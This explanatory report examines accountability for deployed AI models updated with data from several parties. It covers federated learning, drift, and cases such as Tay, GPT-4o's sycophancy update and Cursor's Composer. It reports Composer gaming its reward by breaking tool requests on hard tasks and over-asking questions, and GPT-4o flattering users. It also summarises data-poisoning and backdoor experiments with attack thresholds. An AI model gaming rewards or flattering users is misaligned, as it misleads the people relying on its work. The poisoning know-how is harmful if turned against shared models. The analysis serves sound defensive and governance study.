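# Accountability for deployed AI models that keep learning from several parties' data

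## How a deployed model keeps learning, and from whom

Most AI models stop learning when their developer releases them, but some owners keep updating their models with data or feedback from hospitals, banks, software companies or ordinary users who had no part in building them. Accountability for such a model concerns who must answer for what it does. Often, different organisations release the model, supply the data that changes it and use it. If it starts to behave badly, each can blame the others with some justification.

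A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the usual life cycle, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes it, developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Any feedback they collect afterwards goes into a new version, which they also evaluate, so people use the same model that was tested. This is no longer true when the model keeps updating during use. If a coding assistant's weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions, then after six months they differ from the weights the evaluators tested.

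Giving a model a memory is different from updating its weights. A chatbot that recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file looks up text, and its weights don't change. If the text is harmful, someone can delete it. A harmful pattern in the weights is much harder to remove, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that later updates alter the same weights that were trained to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

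Updates can be rare or constant. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, distinguishes conventional updating, where developers occasionally fix particular problems, from dynamic updating, where they monitor performance constantly but still update in separate steps. In continuous updating, new data routinely flow back into the model. Accountability depends heavily on whether each update produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that somebody can test, release or restore.

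In an invented example, a vendor sells ten hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's vital signs and blood results, and a high score alerts the ward. Every month, each hospital trains the model further on data from its own recent patients. The vendor is the coordinator because it combines these contributions into the next version and issues it. The hospitals are both contributors, because their data change the shared model, and deployers, because they use it under their own authority.

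### Federated learning

The ten hospitals are doing federated learning, in which contributors keep their data and send only model updates to a coordinator. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google developed the method for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), as Google had reason not to collect phone owners' photos and messages. It also works for a handful of institutions. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) calls the phone version "cross-device" and the institutional version, in which a few contributors each have a lot of data, "cross-silo".

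One round runs as follows. The coordinator sends the current weights to the contributors. Each contributor trains that copy on its own records for a while and works out how far the weights have moved. It sends back the movement, and the coordinator averages what it receives:

new weights = old weights + the sum over contributors of (n_k / n) × update_k

Here k labels a contributor, and update_k is the weights after contributor k's local training minus the weights the coordinator sent it. Contributor k trained on n_k records, and n is the total across all contributors in the round, so n_k / n is contributor k's share of the data. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the locally trained models themselves. Since the shares add up to one, the two forms give the same answer. The coordinator then sends out the new weights and the next round begins.

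Suppose Hospital 1 holds 40,000 of the 100,000 records in a round and the other nine hospitals hold the rest. One of the model's weights is currently 0.500. Training at Hospital 1 raises it by 0.10, and training at each of the other nine lowers it by 0.02. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.028, so the weight rises to 0.528 even though training at nine of the ten hospitals lowered it. Some systems, such as *FastSecAgg* (2020), count every contributor equally instead. Under that rule the change is (0.10 − 9 × 0.02) / 10 = −0.008, and the weight falls to 0.492. The hospitals' data are the same in both cases, so the coordinator's choice of averaging rule determines whether the weight rises or falls.

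The coordinator also chooses the model each party starts from, which affects how well the trained models can be averaged. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points produced a bad model. But when both models started from the same point and then trained on different data, their average did better on the full training set than either model alone.

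The coordinator cannot see the data, so it cannot compare one hospital's records with another's to look for errors. According to the European Union guide, federated projects need their own distributed procedures for checking data quality. A coordinator might ask for summary statistics, or test whether adding one contributor's update improves the shared model.

Even the updates can reveal private data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard. In common designs, some weights change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone reading the update could recover the words. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator the sum of the updates but no single contributor's update. In its simplest form, each pair of contributors masks its updates with a privately agreed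 random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. If Hospital 1's true value is 5, Hospital 2's is 8 and their shared number is 40, they send 45 and −32, which the coordinator adds to get the correct total, 13. The real protocol does the arithmetic on a fixed range of whole numbers that wraps around like a clock, so that each masked value looks completely random. For a weighted average, contributors multiply their updates by their record counts before masking, and the coordinator divides the sum by the total count.

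A contributor that drops out midway would leave random numbers uncancelled, so Bonawitz and colleagues have contributors hold pieces of one another's secrets, which the coordinator can use to rebuild the missing masks. A second mask on every update stops a dishonest coordinator from falsely declaring a contributor missing to expose its update. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the participants. According to *DisAgg* (2026), hiding individual contributions has since become a central design requirement for practical federated systems. The masks protect only privacy, and they also hide faulty updates.

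### Online learning

In online learning, the people using a deployed model supply the training signal, often without intending to. They accept a suggestion, rewrite it, complain or tap a heart icon, and the coordinator uses these actions to update the model.

Edits carry the most information. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system that learns from the edits of developers at Tencent Cloud. The system records the code around the cursor, the model's suggestion, and the code that is in its place once the developer has moved on. A second language model trims that final code to the part the developer needed at that moment, and the system treats the result as the answer the model should have given. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The gain carried over to users outside the company, so people who had contributed no data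 received suggestions learned from other people's edits.

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has updated its model more quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes collecting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version and converting the responses into rewards, the scores that training tries to raise. Cursor then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may meet several versions in one day. With the updated model, edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often than with the earlier one, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Each update is still a separate release, so the coordinator can tell which version was running at a given hour if it keeps records.

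A rating contains far less information than an edit, and it may measure something its collectors didn't expect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used a million conversations with Meta AI, an assistant, a tenth of which contained a "love" reaction from the user. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely a reply was to earn that reaction. It gave high scores to warm, emotional replies and often to farewells. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the researchers judged it likely to be useful only for tone and style. It would be odd to hold the users who reacted responsible for a model that says goodbye more affectionately, since none of them had asked for one and the coordinator decided how to use their reactions.

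### Shared fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already capable model further for a narrower purpose. The simplest way for several organisations to share this work is to pool their data with a coordinator, which trains the model on all of it. The coordinator can then read the records, so it has less excuse for missing errors in them.

When data cannot leave an organisation, the organisation can contribute add-on weights instead. The usual technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to one of the model's large matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA adapter has 16,000 numbers instead of a million. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) explains that adapters are used because full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and makes poor use of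 the small datasets that single organisations hold. Adapters can go through the same rounds of local training and averaging as ordinary weights.

*RBLA+* (2026) explains that averaging the two factors separately does not in general give the average of the full updates. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, one organisation's factors might be 1 and 1, and another's −1 and −1. Both products equal 1, so the two organisations' training produced the same change. But averaging the factors first gives 0 for each, so their product is also 0 and the change is lost. One remedy is to fix A for everybody and train only B. Unless a coordinator adopts a remedy like this, the shared model can be wrong even when every contributor sends a sound adapter.

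Some methods combine adapters that already exist. *LoRAccord* (2026) merges them in one round, for models that handle images and text, and accepts adapters trained however their owners chose. This is convenient for the owners, but the party issuing the merged model may have had no say in how any part of it was trained. The sepsis vendor, by contrast, can at least set the training procedure for all ten hospitals.

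### Behavioural drift and where it comes from

Any of these routes may lead next month's model to treat a case differently from today's. Behavioural drift is a change over time in a model's outputs for the same inputs, caused by its updates. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two patients with matching histories, one before an update and one after, and receives two different diagnoses. The later diagnosis may be no better than the earlier one, but drift can also be an improvement, since an update that corrects an old error changes the output too.

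Drift can cause problems even when the model stays accurate. People learn when to trust a model by working with it, and Hatherley cites research in which updates disrupted those habits, so that people and model together performed much worse until the users readjusted. On a sepsis ward, that period of readjustment could be dangerous.

A model can also fail without changing. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. They describe a software update to mammography equipment that subtly altered the images. The AI system reading the images had not changed, but its patient recall rate rose threefold. The group uses "drift" for changes in the data as well as in the model, as much of the medical literature does. When dividing responsibility,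 it helps to distinguish the two, because searching contributors' updates to the model would not reveal the cause in the mammography case.

To tell whether the model or its incoming data has changed, the vendor runs every checkpoint on a fixed set of old patient records. If the scores move, the model has changed. If they hold steady while warnings on the wards get worse, the cause is more likely a change in the incoming data, such as new patients, a new laboratory analyser or a new way of coding diagnoses. Both can happen at once, since changed data from the wards go into the next update.

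Honest contributors cause behavioural drift because they differ from one another. Not all hospitals define sepsis the same way, and Rotalinti and colleagues note that models trained under one definition have done poorly where another applies. If Hospital 4 in the invented example starts counting milder cases, its updates will push the shared model towards more alerts at all ten hospitals, even though nobody has made a mistake. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, add that each round starts from the result of the last, so losses too small to notice in one round can build up over many. They infer this from how the training is structured and do not measure it, but it is hard to dispute if the losses are in the same direction.

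Feedback loops are a separate source, in which the model's own outputs shape the data it learns from next. Suppose the sepsis model raises an alert, a doctor gives antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis. The record now pairs alarming vital signs with a good outcome. A model trained on enough such records will score those signs as less worrying, because its earlier warnings worked. Rotalinti and colleagues note that a deployed sepsis model can affect later data because it may alter the patients' condition, the tests that clinicians order and the link between the measurements and the diagnosis. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found more generally that retraining a deployed model on data containing its own past outputs can make it both more useful and more biased. The paper also derives upper limits on the bias for models that stay well calibrated, meaning roughly that their outputs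 match the frequencies in the data. Feedback loops make accountability difficult because the coordinator, the clinicians and the contributing hospitals may all have behaved well.

Data poisoning here means deliberately supplying data, feedback or updates that make the model behave as the attacker wants. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for attacks where the attacker controls part of the training data. It uses "model poisoning" for attacks that interfere with the weights, for example by sending malicious updates in federated learning. Crude poisoning degrades the whole model, and NIST notes that it can usually be detected from ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains the attacker's chosen trigger.

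Regular updating can itself make a model vulnerable to attack. NIST describes attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators retrain on recent plant data to keep up with normal changes. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can cause the detector to miss a real attack later. In practice, people have also shifted deployed models away from their intended behavior, both by accident and on purpose.

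A model trained on 500 mislabeled sepsis cases receives the same update whether a records clerk mislabeled them through a software error or an insider did so out of malice. Only evidence from outside the model can show which happened.

### Who does what, and who answers for it

In the invented example the roles fall out as follows.

| Party | Supplies data | Issues versions | Uses the model | Harmed by an error |
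|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor (coordinator) | For the first version only | Yes | No | Indirectly, through claims and lost contracts |
| Each of the ten hospitals (contributor and deployer) | Yes, through its updates | No | Yes | Indirectly, through claims and extra work |
| Clinicians | Yes, in the diagnoses they record | No | Yes, at the bedside | Sometimes, through blame |
| Patients | Their records are the data | No | No | Directly: missed sepsis or needless treatment |

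The vendor would often also be the "provider" under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. A provider is the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

Responsibility can mean having a task, being accountable or being liable, which is partly why knowing who did what does not settle who is responsible. A task is a job someone has to do, such as checking records before training. An accountable party must explain and justify the outcome, whoever did the work, and face consequences if the explanation is poor. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation. If the vendor hires a testing firm to check each monthly version, the firm has the task, but the vendor remains accountable to the hospitals for what it releases. Whether either owes an injured patient money depends on the law and on proof.

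Suppose Hospital 7 changes how it codes blood results and tells nobody. Its next update makes the shared model slower to warn, the vendor's tests miss this, and a patient at Hospital 3 dies of sepsis that the previous version would have caught. Hospital 7 was responsible for checking its data and failed to do so. The vendor must account for issuing the version, and Hospital 3 for relying on it in the patient's care. The patient's family has never dealt with Hospital 7 and may have no claim against it.

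## Recorded cases of drift and poisoning, and who answered for them

In the sepsis example, we know from the start that Hospital 7's data changed the model. In real incidents, people have had to work out the cause afterwards, and sometimes they never did. Five cases have enough of a public record to ask what changed, whose data changed it, who noticed first, and who stopped it and answered publicly. In the three older cases, outsiders set out to corrupt a system. In the two recent ones, at OpenAI and Cursor, users behaved normally, and the problem came from how the company turned their behavior into rewards.

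### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the voice of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours, a user of the internet forum 4chan posted a link to the account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, according to O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*. Tay was soon denying the Holocaust. It posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026). Microsoft took it offline within a day of launch.

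How much Tay had learned by then is disputed. It had a "repeat after me" command that made it repeat whatever a user typed, so it could post a vile tweet without the model having changed. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, users' messages became training data, the attackers used the command to fill that data with abuse, and Tay then produced similar abuse unprompted in conversations with innocent users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* likewise describes Tay parroting offensive messages first and generating its own later. But the Microsoft spokesperson it quotes complained only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which could refer to either repetition or learning. Microsoft also said that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability but, as Hershkovitz notes, never disclosed what it was.

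The unprompted tweets suggest that Tay retained something from its attackers' messages. They don't prove that its weights changed, since a chatbot can also store other people's phrases and look them up. Comparing a copy of Tay saved on the morning of its release with one saved that night would have settled the question. If the two copies, with any stored phrases removed, had replied differently to the same harmless messages, that would have shown that the model itself had changed.

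Whether Tay was only repeating users' words or learning from them affects how much blame the attackers deserve for changing the model, but it makes less difference to Microsoft. The company had either built the command that made Tay repeat them or let strangers supply its training data without adequate filtering. Twitter users could see the tweets as they appeared and were probably the first to notice the problem. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March, blaming a coordinated attack but also admitting "a critical oversight". MITRE identifies the attackers only as 4chan users, so Microsoft was the only named party that could answer for the incident.

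### Gmail's filter and VirusTotal's labels

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports that it has misclassified a message. Bursztein, the head of Google's anti-abuse research, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly mark huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that the retrained filter will let more of their mail through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is a clear case of data poisoning because the spammers knowingly supply false labels. Bursztein calls them attempts and reports no lasting damage to the filter.

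As one defence, Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can supply. If 1,000 accounts each mark 500 spam messages as legitimate, they add 500,000 false labels. With a limit of five per account, they add only 5,000, and the spammers would need 100 times as many accounts to do the same damage. They may be able to buy that many on the active black market Bursztein describes, which grew up partly because services limit how often one account can use them.

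Bursztein's other defences work even if the false labels enter the training data. Before releasing a retrained filter, the coordinator compares it with the previous one, for example in a "dark launch", where the new filter classifies real traffic but its results have no effect. The coordinator also tests the new filter on a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of attacks and ordinary messages that every version must classify correctly.

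Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from an attack carried it out. Google has seen attackers pile fake approval onto other people's legitimate content, either to hide their own involvement or to get the innocent owners punished. A coordinator that traces a bad update to one hospital's account should check whether the hospital actually sent it.

Google controls the filter it has to defend, but a false label on VirusTotal can spread to many companies' products, because the service collects antivirus verdicts on suspicious files and shares them with security companies. In one such incident, which MITRE dates to 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's files and demands payment. They found that someone had submitted many samples in a short time. The samples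 had the same compile time, which is when source code is turned into a runnable file, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The uploader had used a tool called metame, which automatically rewrites a program's code, to make variants of a single original.

Most of the mutant samples would not run, but several vendors labeled them as the ransomware anyway. MITRE considers this poisoning of the data that models use to recognise that family. MITRE gives no figures for the effect on any detector, so that effect is less well established than the contamination. It lists the attacker as unknown and names nobody who removed the samples or answered for the labels.

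Antivirus companies had been arguing about shared labels since at least 2010, when the Russian company Kaspersky Lab publicised a test of whether its competitors were copying its verdicts. According to a Reuters account quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a German computer magazine made ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's product detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says there were 20 files and that it gave them all to the media afterwards.

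In 2012 somebody uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false alarms at several companies, including Kaspersky. The vendors met privately in October 2013 to discuss who might have done it and why. Two years later, Reuters reported claims by anonymous former employees that Kaspersky had sabotaged rivals. The company denied this and said it was still unclear who had made the 2012 uploads.

Boris Sharov, chief executive of the rival firm Dr.Web, argued that the companies that copied the labels were also at fault. Dr.Web had sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files, openly described as clean, and seven antivirus products flagged them. A week later, half of the products flagged them. Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity that a company that analysed every file itself would never be fooled like this. But Kaspersky Lab calls the exchange of trusted threat data critical to everyone's security,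 and sharing saves little effort if each recipient has to repeat all the analysis. Still, each vendor decided how much to check before passing a label on to its customers, and it can answer for that decision even if nobody finds the uploader. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) could still get antivirus products to flag harmless files in laboratory tests.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

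OpenAI updated the model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, separate reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

A small change in the weighting can reverse which reply wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the frank reply wins. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the scores are:

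frank reply = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering reply = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

The flattering reply now scores higher overall, so training pushes the model towards it, even though neither reply has changed and the main signal is still higher for the frank one.

OpenAI's own explanation is similar. It believes the update weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable replies, probably made the shift worse. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. OpenAI describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

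OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, including those of behavior, generally looked good. In an A/B test, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, those who got the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

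OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. The model should therefore do well on the test even if it earns those ratings through flattery. Adding more users would not have fixed this, because an independent check needed a measure that flattery could not improve.

As an informal check before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the model. Some of them said that this version "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

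The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which was possible only because it still had the earlier checkpoint. The rollback took about 24 hours.

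OpenAI took responsibility for the update and did not blame the people whose ratings had gone into it, writing, "It's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly." That seems right, because here, as with the "love" reactions to Meta AI, the coordinator decided how to use the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so most of those affected had presumably never rated anything.

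OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would let problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test results looked good. It would release some updates to volunteers first, and change how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

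OpenAI's last promise was to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so users who noticed a difference had no announcement to compare it with. These promises are specific enough for outsiders to check some of them, such as whether a release came with a notice. But only OpenAI can see whether a tester's doubts stop a later release, unless it publishes the decision.

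### Cursor's Composer

OpenAI's update was one of five major ones in about a year, whereas Cursor can release a new checkpoint of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. Cursor releases so often partly because Jackson and colleagues want the feedback to come from the same version of the model that they are about to adjust. Training on reactions to an older version raises the risk of reinforcing a behavior beyond the point where it helps.

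The gains of 2% to 3% described earlier, in edits kept and dissatisfied messages avoided, came from A/B tests of Composer 1.5. Latency, the delay before a response, also fell by 10.3% in those tests. The first two gains are modest. They are based on what users did with the code or wrote next, which is harder to influence through flattery than a thumbs-up rating. But users can keep code that nobody has checked, so these are still imperfect measures of quality.

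Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Composer uses tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and it does so by writing a request in a fixed format. Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid request. This created an escape from hard tasks. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task where Composer has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns on average:

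0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

Cursor's model Composer learned to break its requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because broken requests were not counted as failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a success earns 1, a failure −1 and a broken request 0. A model then scores higher on average by breaking the request whenever its chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken requests as failures, so in this example they would earn −1, which is worse than trying.

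The other case was harder to spot because the behavior looked reasonable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Good programmers also ask when instructions are ambiguous, but the reward did not limit how often Composer could do so. The share of interactions with an edit would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

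Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done will object, making each attempted hack a kind of bug report. They acknowledge that this holds only if the reward captures what users want, and the GPT-4o update suggests that users may reward a fault for a while before they object to it. Cursor's own example is also mixed evidence, because the company's monitoring caught the excess of questions and the post mentions no complaints from users. The post also gives no dates for the two faults and no count of the users who encountered them. A customer who wanted to know whether a faulty checkpoint had worked on its code would have to ask Cursor for the release records.

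Later versions involve more companies. Composer 2, released in March 2026, and its successor 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published for others to use, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor trained it further on code and then by reinforcement learning. A second supplier, Fireworks, provides infrastructure for running the model. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the system Cursor and Fireworks use to send out new weights is also used for the live updates from user feedback.

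That system has to move a model of about one terabyte between data centers. Since a training step changes only some of the weights, it sends a compressed record of the differences, which may be 20 times smaller than the model, and rebuilds an exact copy at the other end. The exact copy helps to rule out one explanation of a fault, that customers received different weights from the ones Cursor had trained. Dzhulgakov explains that the same weights can still give slightly different results, because computers round numbers as they add them and the additions can happen in a different order. The model sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised parts, and a tiny difference can change which parts it uses.

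Each company in the chain could therefore have caused a different kind of fault. Moonshot could have left a flaw in the original weights, and Fireworks could have served the model incorrectly. Customers supplied the interactions, so one customer's habits could affect the code another receives. But Cursor chose the base model, set the rewards and approved each checkpoint, and both faults it reported came from its reward rules. Outsiders can't easily examine those rules, and Cassano would not discuss the reward signal for Composer 2 when the interviewer asked about it.

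A coordinator can also be sold. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' work together. After a sale, a customer who found a fault in code from an earlier checkpoint would need the new owner to have kept the old checkpoints and release records.

### The missing federated case

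There seems to be no well-documented poisoning of a federated model in real use. Hershkovitz's primer lists distributed and collaborative learning among the places an attacker can target, but none of its four main cases is federated. Besides Tay, they are a demonstration that attackers could corrupt Wikipedia and image datasets, a Russian-linked network that plants its stories as Wikipedia sources, and a research attack on a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner.

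This is weak evidence that federated systems are safe. Anyone on Twitter could read Tay's posts, and hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. Only the staff of a few wards would see a hospital model's risk scores, and they might attribute a bad score to an unusual patient. If the hospitals used secure aggregation, the vendor could not examine individual updates. Neither the vendor nor the hospitals would gain much by publicising a failure they could not explain.

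The answers for the five recorded cases are these.

| Case | What changed | Whose data changed it | Who noticed first | Who stopped it and answered publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Tay posted abuse; how far the model itself changed is disputed | Twitter users, some recruited on 4chan | Probably Twitter users | Microsoft did both |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Spammers tried to shift what counts as spam; no lasting damage reported | Spam groups, through false "not spam" reports | Google, as far as is known | Google defended the filter and described the attempts |
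| VirusTotal, 2020 | Several vendors labeled files as ransomware although most would not run | An unknown uploader | McAfee | McAfee reported it; nobody is on record as stopping it or answering for it |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Replies became more sycophantic | ChatGPT users, through ratings that OpenAI weighted; OpenAI's other changes may have contributed | Some OpenAI testers sensed a problem before release | OpenAI did both |
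| Composer, 2026 | Broken tool requests on hard tasks; too many questions and too few edits | Cursor's users, through interactions that Cursor scored | Cursor's monitoring caught the fall in edits; unstated for the broken requests | Cursor did both |

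## What experiments show about how contributions change a shared model

There is no good public record of one hospital or company corrupting a federated model, so the best evidence on how much a single contributor could do comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers deliberately put bad data into a training set, train the model and measure how it behaves. Their results depend heavily on the model, the training method and the behavior they tried to plant.

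Many of these experiments plant a backdoor. They usually report an attack success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker wanted when the trigger is present.

### Ratings from a single user

The ratings that went into the GPT-4o update came from people who weren't trying to change the model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one user could do deliberately. Their attacker can ask questions and give thumbs up or down, like any other user, but can't write the model's replies. So the attacker asks questions in a way that sometimes draws out a false answer, and gives it a thumbs up whenever it appears.

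The researchers used language models with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. In the main test they trained on 2,000 ratings, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection that stood in for ordinary users. The false claim was about an invented animal. When given a true and a false statement about it, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time. After training, it chose the false one 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question the researchers would later ask. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a coordinator that checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

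Adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time. It did so 34% of the time without any poisoned ratings, so the attack added 39 percentage points.

These are multiple-choice results, and the attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It mostly gave its original answer when asked openly about the invented animal or the false news, even when 40% of the ratings were poisoned. False answers appeared only when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, and then in 16% of replies. Computer code was an exception, as 200 poisoned ratings were enough to make the model write code with a known security flaw in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already tends to do than to make it accept a new fact.

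The effect also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies where one is preferred, the effect was only 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, but it is far below 51% or 65%. A coordinator may therefore protect a model better by changing the training method than by asking more of its users. A limit of five ratings per account, like the one in the Gmail example, would also force this attacker to use 40 accounts instead of one.

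Feedback can make a model worse even when nobody is attacking it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for praise and complaints in real conversations, then trained models towards the replies that users had praised and away from those they had complained about. Vicuna-7B fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a benchmark of difficult questions from real users and stayed level on an easier one. Mistral-7B improved on both, though only barely on one. Part of the problem may be that users often praised the model for answering requests it should have refused.

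### The number of bad examples and their share

A contributor may be able to corrupt a shared model even when its data make up a tiny share of the total. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training data that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

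Fine-tuning, which is closer to what contributors do to a deployed model, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ninety examples are 9% of the smaller dataset and 0.09% of the larger one.

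This is a problem for any rule that limits each contributor to a percentage of the data. A 1% limit allows 10 examples in a dataset of 1,000, which is probably too few for this attack. In a dataset of 100,000, it allows 1,000, which is more than enough. A limit on the number of examples would not weaken as the dataset grows.

It is harder to say what that number should be. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 examples for a backdoor that made models obey harmful requests. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) needed even fewer to corrupt a LoRA adapter. But agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, seem harder to corrupt. *SilentCall* (2026) tested whether an agent could be made to use a tool without the user knowing, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether bad behavior could be planted in an agent through its original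 training text.

| Experiment | Stage of training | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Fine-tuning an adapter | 31% success with 15 examples, over 90% with 24 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning | Success rises quickly after about 50 |
| Souly and colleagues, German | Fine-tuning | Over 80% success at 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Original training | 100 fail, 250 work |
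| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning an agent | Never works below 750, often works from about 1,000 |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Original training of an agent | With 50,000, the trigger works on about 1% of prompts |

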